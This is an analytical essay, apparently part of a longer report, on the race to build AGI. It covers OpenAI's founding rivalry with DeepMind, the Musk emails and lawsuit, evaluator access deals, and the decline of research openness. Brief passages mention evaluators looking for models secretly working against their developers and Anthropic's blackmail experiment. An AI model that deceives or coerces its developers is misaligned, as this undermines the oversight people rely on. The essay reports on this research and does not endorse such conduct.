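Anthropic has largely kept its promise about evaluators. In October it agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic staff can share nearly everything with them except user data, legal information and details of how the models are built. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only information in categories defined in advance. Anthropic has also been in contact with other evaluators, which will receive different levels of access.

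On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models are secretly working against their developers, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

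In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the evaluators good choices but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. The evaluators get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, chosen to suit each assessment, rather than an employee's general access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary White House accord it had signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. thezvi hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

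OpenAI made its promise in response to Anthropic's, so this is a small test of whether one company will match another's restraint, and OpenAI partly did. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing time, and a company could gain far more by failing to match an actual slowdown. There is also no obvious penalty for falling short. In the RAND model, a broken agreement restarts the race, but Anthropic would gain nothing by sending METR's staff away because OpenAI had given its own evaluators less access.

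The slowdown itself is much less evident. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the finding covered only the period up to October and can't show whether the company later changed its pace. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps that Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. A law that applied to every American company would remove the fear that a careful one would lose its place to a domestic rival. But it would not bind developers in China, and a government that thinks it is in a race with China may be reluctant to pass it.

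## OpenAI's founding as a rival to DeepMind

OpenAI was founded in 2015, partly because its founders feared that Google would build AGI first and control it alone. Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI company led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. The game models do not explain why anyone would found a new team, since they start with a fixed number of teams.

The founders' emails became public after one of them, Elon Musk, sued OpenAI in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, combines emails from the court record with others that OpenAI published in its defence. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from Internal Tech Emails, has the same wording for two of the most important exchanges. Each side had reason to pick emails that helped its case, and some passages are blacked out. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told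 one another but an incomplete record of what they thought.

### Getting there before Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

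A month later Altman sent Musk a plan to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk agreed to everything. The plan would have spread the benefits of AI widely but left very few people in charge of it. If the first project could shut out all the others, having a well-intentioned group finish first would mainly change who was in control.

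Greg Brockman, who was recruiting the first researchers, wanted OpenAI to be a neutral group and hoped to shift the discussion "towards being about humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But OpenAI had to compete with Google for people from the start. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, which OpenAI (2024) published in its defence, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the whole team "massive counteroffers". The next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore other offers.

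The most important recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. Musk later testified that hiring Sutskever ended his own friendship with the Google co-founder Larry Page, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

### From counterweight to front-runner

In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. A few days later he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind win would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy", and that OpenAI should therefore pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

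The founders' solution was to have several capable systems instead of one. In March 2016, Brockman wrote in a draft answer for *Wired* that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". This works only if their capabilities stay about the same. If the first AGI could quickly pull ahead, a second laboratory a few months behind would offer little protection, and OpenAI would have had to build AGI first to be sure of preventing DeepMind from winning everything.

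In July 2017, 20 months after Brockman's email about neutrality, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to have the best results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He said exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras would put it "far ahead of the competition" if the chips were as good as promised. He thought that with enough money OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

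China had also become a reason to hurry. That month Musk forwarded an article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to company in 2018 and, at some point, to a government project.

### The dispute over an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders had concluded that AGI would need far more computing power than donations could pay for, and in the autumn of 2017 they negotiated over turning OpenAI into a company. OpenAI (2024) says in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive. Musk described less extreme terms in an email of 13 September, writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would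 grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people, and at 16 he would have a quarter of the influence.

Brockman and Sutskever almost accepted. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, had noted in August that they might give Musk nearly full control for the first two or three years if he spent enough time on the company. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad" guarantee that no single person would end up with absolute control of AGI.

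On 20 September they changed their minds. In an email headed "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever wrote for both of them that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but his behaviour in the negotiations had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," they wrote, adding that they shared the concern. They therefore thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

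Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI, so a threat to leave would no longer restrain him. This is Fearon's commitment problem, because by then Musk could break a promise to share power.

They also questioned Altman's motives, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main aim. Musk replied to the email nine minutes later. He wrote that he had "had enough" and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being.

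Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their best-known backer over this, which suggests they meant what they wrote about dictatorship. They also had financial reasons to resist. The size of their shares was still in dispute, and they admitted that the prospect of making money within a few years had influenced their earlier decisions. Still, the belief that AGI could give one person control of the world had led them to limit an ally's power as well as to compete with Google.

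### Musk's departure

By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He favoured attaching it to his car company, Tesla, though he thought even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was little more than zero. Brockman wanted OpenAI to expand on its own. He also argued that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", so OpenAI should refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

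On 16 February Zilis urged Musk to act against DeepMind directly. According to PC Gamer, she wrote that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted he could do so "in a meaningful way" and suggested they talk by phone. The exchange is not evidence that he tried, but it shows that fear of a single winner could lead someone close to OpenAI to consider holding back a rival years before anyone had AGI.

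Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. According to OpenAI, he said that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself. That December, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to them at 0% unless it changed dramatically. He also thought it needed billions of dollars a year, and in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company to raise money on that scale. Because of that change, his forecast was never fully tested, but he had probably overestimated how hard DeepMind would be to catch.

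### What the emails cannot show about DeepMind

Musk gave no source for the "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The fears of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever are also evidence only of what they believed, and don't show that Hassabis wanted to rule the world. Readers of the LessWrong compilation wondered why the founders singled out Hassabis. One guessed that it was because Google had bought DeepMind, and another pointed to his success at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards betraying one's allies. Success at that game is very weak evidence of how someone would use AGI.

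Nando de Freitas, then a senior DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis, rejected the accusations. "Most of what is said about DeepMind in these letters is absolute rubbish," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said that he and his colleagues were just scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it, and that Musk and others had abused DeepMind's openness in letting them into its laboratories. Unlike Musk, de Freitas knew the company from the inside, but he was also defending his own past work and might not have known what his employer would do with AGI.

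The fear that Google was too far ahead has better support. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, agreed in testimony that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015. Someone who expected the first AGI to give its owner control of the world could worry about that lead without thinking badly of Hassabis, because his intentions would not determine who later controlled DeepMind's technology. Musk's assurances similarly did not satisfy Brockman and Sutskever.

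### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that tried to address the danger of a race to AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The published text, in the policy database ETO AGORA, leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

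The Charter's promise resembles the follower's promise not to overtake in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the follower's promise has to be binding, and the Charter names nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough to AGI or safe enough. In 2018 DeepMind was the project most likely to build AGI first. OpenAI's founders had told one another that they did not trust DeepMind with AGI, so the Charter's promise might not have covered the rival they had most in mind.

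The promise still formally stands. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its new for-profit company to adopt the Charter as its principles. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) but pointed out that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to appear to be legally binding. The attorneys general could still act if OpenAI broke its agreements with them.

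OpenAI has put less emphasis on its promise to step aside for a rival. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, which oppose the concentration of power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). They do not mention stepping aside (index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*). The promise is still in the Charter, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) checked that month and found unchanged since at least March 2019.

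It is debatable whether events have triggered OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that gets close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's mission might require it to stop competing in some circumstances, but does not claim that they have arisen. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts suggest that the promise's timing condition has become easier to meet. But the promise also requires a rival to get close first, and OpenAI would see no such rival if it believed it was ahead. Its leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI when they released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

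OpenAI could also decide that no rival is safe enough. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. That is a good reason for everyone to slow down, but it also makes deciding which competitor deserves OpenAI's help harder.

### How the lawsuit ended

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He wanted Altman removed, its restructuring reversed and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims.

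Musk and OpenAI disputed when he should have known what the company was becoming. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI answered that he had been close enough to know much earlier, and that the time limits for filing, three years for one claim and two for another, had run out (The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*). Because the case was dismissed on timing, the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

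The documents matter more than the verdict for the history of the race. They include Zilis's message about Hassabis, Musk's account of hiring Sutskever, Nadella's testimony, and undated notes in which the writer mentions "race dynamics vs Demis" and concludes "gotta get there first". PC Gamer attributes the notes to Altman, but the passages it quotes do not identify the writer.

### Less danger of one controller, or more danger of a race

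On one reading, OpenAI did what its founders intended. Google is no longer the only strong laboratory, which makes it less likely that any one company will gain a decisive advantage. OpenAI still defends competition in these terms. In its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

The other reading is that the founders started the race they feared, though "started" is probably too strong. Facebook was already offering some researchers more than OpenAI could, and in July 2017 Sutskever estimated that one Google division had about 100,000 of the processors used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. But Altman, who assumed that AI would arrive whatever he did, helped to make it arrive sooner. OpenAI aimed to close the gap with its rivals, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, closing that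 gap makes a race dangerous.

Both readings can be true, because the same decision can reduce one danger and increase the other. Suppose a follower thinks the leader's victory would be as bad as a disaster, which is close to how Musk wrote about DeepMind. In the model, a leader with no follower can be completely safe, but the risk of disaster is 50% with this follower 0.5 behind and 80% with it 0.2 behind. Founding the second team still makes sense to the follower, because a certain victory for the leader is worth nothing to it, while even a small chance of winning safely is worth something. Anyone who would find the leader's victory acceptable would be better off without the second team. The case for founding OpenAI as a rival therefore depended heavily on how bad a DeepMind victory would have been, and the emails contain almost no evidence about that.

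The pattern partly repeated itself when distrust of leading laboratories helped produce two more competitors, Anthropic and xAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over issues including how to develop powerful AI safely. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split led to a race-like contest for ever more powerful models. Musk founded xAI in 2023, after losing the struggle for control of OpenAI. He had said five years earlier that he would build a rival to Google himself. His motives are harder to separate, since he had a grievance and a commercial interest as well as a stated fear of concentrated power. Neither case is as clear as OpenAI's, whose founders wrote at the time that they feared a single winner.

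## How leading laboratories came to publish less

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Sam Altman told an interviewer that anything it developed would be "available to everyone". By 2023 the company would not say how large its best model was. Google DeepMind and Meta have also become more guarded. A laboratory that expected the first AGI to shut out all its rivals would have good reason to hide its methods, so the change could be evidence for step 5. But a laboratory might also withhold research because it fears malicious or careless people would misuse it, or because it sells a product and doesn't want to help competitors.

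### The emails of January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Elon Musk about interviews in which Musk and Altman had been praising open-source AI. Hassabis wrote that there were many good arguments that their approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to a blog post that made some of them and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The exchange appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

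Musk forwarded the email, and Ilya Sutskever answered the same day. Sutskever wrote that the post was about a fast takeoff. If one happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He said it would therefore make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

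Sutskever argued for future secrecy because he feared misuse. He did not mention the risk that a rival would use OpenAI's work to overtake it. But he favored openness in the meantime because it helped OpenAI compete with Google for researchers. A company that publishes partly to attract staff will probably publish less once it has other ways to attract them.

OpenAI's public promise was also broader than the plan its leaders discussed in private. In a 2024 post, OpenAI cited the email to show that Musk had known its mission did not require it to give AGI away. In the main text, OpenAI quoted the email's words about not sharing the science but left out the remark about recruitment.

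Hassabis also had an interest in the question, because he ran the leading laboratory and its lead would shrink if a well-funded newcomer gave good research to everyone. That is a reason to be careful about his motives, but it does not weaken the argument he sent to Musk.

### Alexander's case against open-source AI

The blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, was by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2015), who thought that OpenAI's founders were worrying about the wrong person. When the interviewer asked whether their work would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman had answered that many AI systems in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Alexander instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first.

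In a fair race to build superintelligence, Dr. Amoral beats Dr. Good because he skips the testing that she does. Her best hope is that the cleverest researchers join her and give her a lead. If she publishes their discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a superintelligence while she is still testing hers. Openness therefore lets the most careless developer determine how fast the race goes.

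Alexander's argument depends on a fast takeoff and on advanced AI being hard to control. To support the first, he cited evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He inferred that a small improvement in design can greatly increase ability. The second half of this comparison is weak, because human brains changed little between spears and nuclear weapons. People made that advance mostly by accumulating and sharing knowledge, which is closer to Hanson's picture of many parties improving together than to a single system pulling ahead.

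Alexander also argued that openness would bring little benefit if he was wrong about takeoff. If AI developed slowly and stayed under control, one company might dominate the market, as Microsoft once did with Windows, but competitors could overtake it, as they overtook Microsoft, or governments could break it up. If AI instead let its owner defeat an army before anyone could react, and still obeyed its owner, Dr. Evil would be a real danger and nobody should give him the research.

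This argument leaves out a lead that grows over a decade or so, like those in Sytsma's simulations. Such a lead could grow slowly enough for everyone to see and still be very hard to reverse, and publishing the leader's methods might be one of the few things that would help. The argument also assumes that Dr. Good is ahead, but if Dr. Amoral leads, publication helps Dr. Good catch up. Alexander seems to have recognized this, since he ended by worrying that several teams of Dr. Amorals were already rushing forward and that OpenAI was "an act of desperation".

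People who worked on AI safety disagreed about this. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. That fear had led OpenAI's founders to promise openness.

### How openness affects a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom tried to work out what effect openness would have as AI approached superintelligence. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader.

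He thought this would make the final stage of a race more dangerous in two ways. First, a leader could no longer pause without losing its lead. If a control method took six months to design and test, and nobody could begin until the rest of the system was finished, a team two months ahead would fall behind by doing the work. Second, a leader would also fall behind if it used a safety method that made its system less effective, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one of them is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

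Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much publishing could reduce the leader's safety. The leader chooses a safety level s = D/e, where D is its lead and e is the enmity between teams. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, half because of better methods and half because of more computers. It chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If it publishes its methods, its lead falls to 0.2 and its safety level to 0.4, so the risk rises to 60%.

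But Bostrom also thought openness would make it less likely that one developer could monopolise the benefits of AI or that a singleton would form. He was unsure whether making a singleton less likely would be good. If some future technology, such as cheap engineered microorganisms, made attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers might be unable to contain it. He also doubted Altman and Brockman's hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same published design might all share the same flaw.

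Openness also gives small teams a better chance of winning, provided that the last step requires a new idea and not a very large computer. If everyone works in secret, each team has to make every discovery itself, and a team ten times as large as another is more than ten times as likely to finish first. If all the ideas but one are public, the larger team is only about ten times as likely to finish first.

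The belief that one project could win everything can therefore lead a developer either to publish or to keep its work secret. OpenAI's founders held something close to this belief, and they promised to share their work because they were behind and feared that Google would win. A developer that is ahead and trusts itself would decide not to share its work. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and goals was likely to be good in either case.

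### What OpenAI stopped sharing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it published most of its research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter gives no commercial reason for publishing less, and at the time OpenAI had almost nothing to sell.

The first well-known case came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for purposes such as writing fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the largest in November. It also published a paper describing how the model worked. Withholding the model while publishing the method fits a fear of misuse quite well, because someone who wants to produce fake news needs the model, whereas a well-funded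 rival can build its own if it knows the method.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but wrote that it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, the strategy of releasing systems one after another so that society can adapt to each. A company can follow that strategy without explaining how it made its models, and Altman's principles do not mention publishing research.

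OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers in March 2023, but the accompanying report gave no details of the model's size, design, training data, training method or the computing power behind it. This was roughly the reverse of what OpenAI had done with GPT-2. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, according to an article from The Verge reproduced on downes.ca. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI complained that the 98-page report disclosed nothing about the training data.

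Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that both reasons were self-evident. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy* reports that staying ahead of the competition came first. Sutskever also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Boucher's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article* quotes his explanation that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, making it open-source was a bad idea. He had told Musk something similar seven years earlier, though his later remarks sound like a change of mind.

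Hiding a model's size does little to stop a criminal who can pay to use the model, so competition explains the omissions better than fear of misuse by customers does. The omissions could still serve Alexander's purpose, because Dr. Amoral will take longer to build something as powerful as GPT-4 if he doesn't know how OpenAI trained it. A laboratory would withhold the same details for either reason, and the report does not show how much weight OpenAI gave to each.

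According to Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, some critics said the lack of information also made it harder to develop safeguards against the threats such systems pose.

### Embargoes at DeepMind and a retreat at Meta

In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design that GPT-4 and nearly all other large language models use. OpenAI built products on it before Google had comparable ones. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had since made it harder for its researchers to publish. As Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so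 that its teams could continue to contribute to the wider research community.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers never came out. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Publishing the work on Google's models would have embarrassed the company in front of customers. Competition is a less obvious reason to withhold the work on OpenAI's models, since it would have embarrassed a rival, though Google may have wanted to avoid retaliation.

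One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the Transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. A former colleague said that the company now cared more about products and less about publishing for the public good. The researchers are unnamed and some had left DeepMind, but the company's reply did not dispute that its publishing rules had changed.

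Meta instead gave away the weights of its Llama models, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Bostrom had described how a firm can profit from giving away software if this raises demand for something else it owns. Meta earned its money from advertising, so a cheap supply of good AI models suited it. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open-source. By then Meta was already disclosing less about how it built the models it gave away.

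### What the transparency index measures

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency since 2023. The indicators cover how a company made its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
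| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was still the latest edition when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026. The score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and set a higher standard for several of them. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

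The rise in 2024 is also less impressive than it looks, because much of it came from new information that companies disclosed when the index's researchers asked them for reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that 2024 was the first year the researchers requested reports, and that each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average.

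Rankings within a single year are more useful because every company faces the same indicators. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral's fell from 55 to 18 (Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*). OpenAI lost 14 points, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six or fewer. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

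Developers that release a model's weights can still disclose little about how they made it. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but they scored only 32 and 26. It is now hard to find out even how most models were trained. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that in 2025 developers most often released notable models only through an online service and rarely shared the training code.

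OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored in the middle of the index, while the lowest scores, 14 each, went to xAI and to Midjourney, which is best known for generating images. If belief in a single winner were the main cause of secrecy, one would expect the companies closest to AGI to score lowest. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may insist on knowing what they are buying. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how highly each company prioritizes transparency. The index is only a rough guide to secrecy about research, however, because companies also earn points for publishing other things, such as their rules for users.

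### How much ordinary rivalry explains

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom observed that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their AI research, but that more applied companies were often more secretive. Those applied companies presumably had no special beliefs about AGI. The large laboratories adopted the same secrecy as they came to depend on selling AI.

The timing at Google supports this explanation. Hassabis was already warning against openness in January 2016, but DeepMind kept publishing major work for years. Google published the Transformer when it was ahead in research, and DeepMind tightened its publication rules after OpenAI had beaten Google to a popular product. By then more money was at stake, though Hassabis's beliefs about AGI had not obviously changed. A six-month embargo also makes most sense as a way to sell a product before competitors can copy it. It would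 protect a lead in a race to AGI only if the race were almost over, since otherwise rivals would get the method in time to use it.

Companies that keep their methods secret still advertise their results. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model, so the manuscripts can advance mathematics and impress customers and investors, while rivals learn little from them about how to build the system. A company that expected to fight its rivals for control of the world might prefer to conceal what its best system could do.

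Other conduct is harder to explain as ordinary competition. Sutskever planned for secrecy before OpenAI had any business, and the company withheld GPT-2 when its business was still small. Companies have also kept publishing safety research that reflects poorly on them, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiment. OpenAI had predicted this pattern in its Charter, expecting to publish less research on capabilities and more on safety.

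In some cases the two motives cannot be separated, even in principle. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, it said the redacted information could accelerate other developers. A company that thinks its rivals are reckless will regard slowing them down as a safety measure, and it will also make more money if it succeeds. Commercial rivalry seems enough to explain most of the secrecy since 2022, especially at Google. Belief in a decisive race may have added to the secrecy, but little in the public record can be explained only by that belief.

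### Hiring and rediscovery

DeepMind's record since it tightened its publication rules offers little evidence that secrecy protects a lead. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that the laboratory has lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release dates. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. Withholding papers did not make up for the laboratory's slower progress, though it might have fallen even further behind if it had published more.

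Secrecy may also have made it harder for DeepMind to keep its researchers. Bostrom noted that many of them, particularly the most talented young ones, want to publish because it builds their reputation. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a research firm that uses public information to track about 20,900 technical staff at ten companies. DeepMind was hiring about twelve people for every one who left in 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Its share of technical hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6%.

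Zeki's researchers suggest only that the publication rules "may have weakened" DeepMind's appeal. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large offers of cash and shares, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the race. Where people went is also evidence against the idea that they left in order to publish. Over twelve months, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, none of which is notably more open. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish would probably have chosen a university.

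These moves matter for the race because researchers take their knowledge with them. Three competitors hired 60% of the people who left, including Noam Shazeer, a former co-leader of the Gemini project, who joined OpenAI. A contract can forbid him to hand over documents, but it is much harder to stop him from remembering which approaches worked or steering his new colleagues away from the ones that failed.

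A rival may also find the same idea independently. Suppose this would take twelve months, and that each month there is a 10% chance that the idea leaks first through someone who changes jobs. The leader can then expect to keep the idea to itself for about seven months if it never publishes, and for nearly five if it publishes after a six-month embargo. Permanent secrecy therefore gains it only two or three months. If AI doubled the rival's pace, so that rediscovery took six months, the leader could expect to keep the idea for nearly five months under either policy.

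Bostrom points out that a company may have an effective monopoly for a while even if it publishes a full explanation of its idea, because copying takes time and effort. The leader's gain from secrecy is the additional delay, which will be longest for methods that are easy to copy but hard to guess.

### Distillation and theft

A follower can learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival made it. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost, though imitation alone is unlikely to take the copy far beyond the original. It also works only on models that the follower can use. A leader that sells access to its system while keeping its methods secret, as Kokotajlo suggests it could, is therefore still exposed, because any customer might be collecting training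 data.

The leader can respond by hiding part of the output. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI did not show users the full text of this reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, it said. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in the same way. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) counts R1 as surpassing o1, though he is an investor judging his own forecast. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek published a training method of its own. Either way, hiding the reasoning did not hold back a capable follower for long. The release of o1 had also shown everyone that the approach worked, as the bombing of Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb could be built.

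A follower gains more from stealing a model's weights than from any of these. The weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model, given enough suitable computers. In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Stricter rules about publishing papers would not have prevented this leak. To protect its weights, a laboratory needs good computer security and has to limit how many people can access them.

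If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief also gains the same automated researchers as the leader. It would not automatically get the data, training code or results of failed experiments, which also help in building the next model. If capability doubled every month, a model stolen three months ago would be only an eighth as capable as the leader's current one. The thief could keep the delay from growing by stealing again or by using the stolen model to do its own research. It might stay about three months behind if it had as many computers as the leader, but with far fewer it would fall further behind, even if it had stolen everything the leader knew at the time.

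## Governments, sabotage and the incentive to strike first

A government that falls behind can try to steal the leader's model or sabotage its project. It has most reason to choose sabotage if it believes step 3, that the winner will be able to override everyone else. That belief is also the leading country's main reason to race.

### The case for winning first

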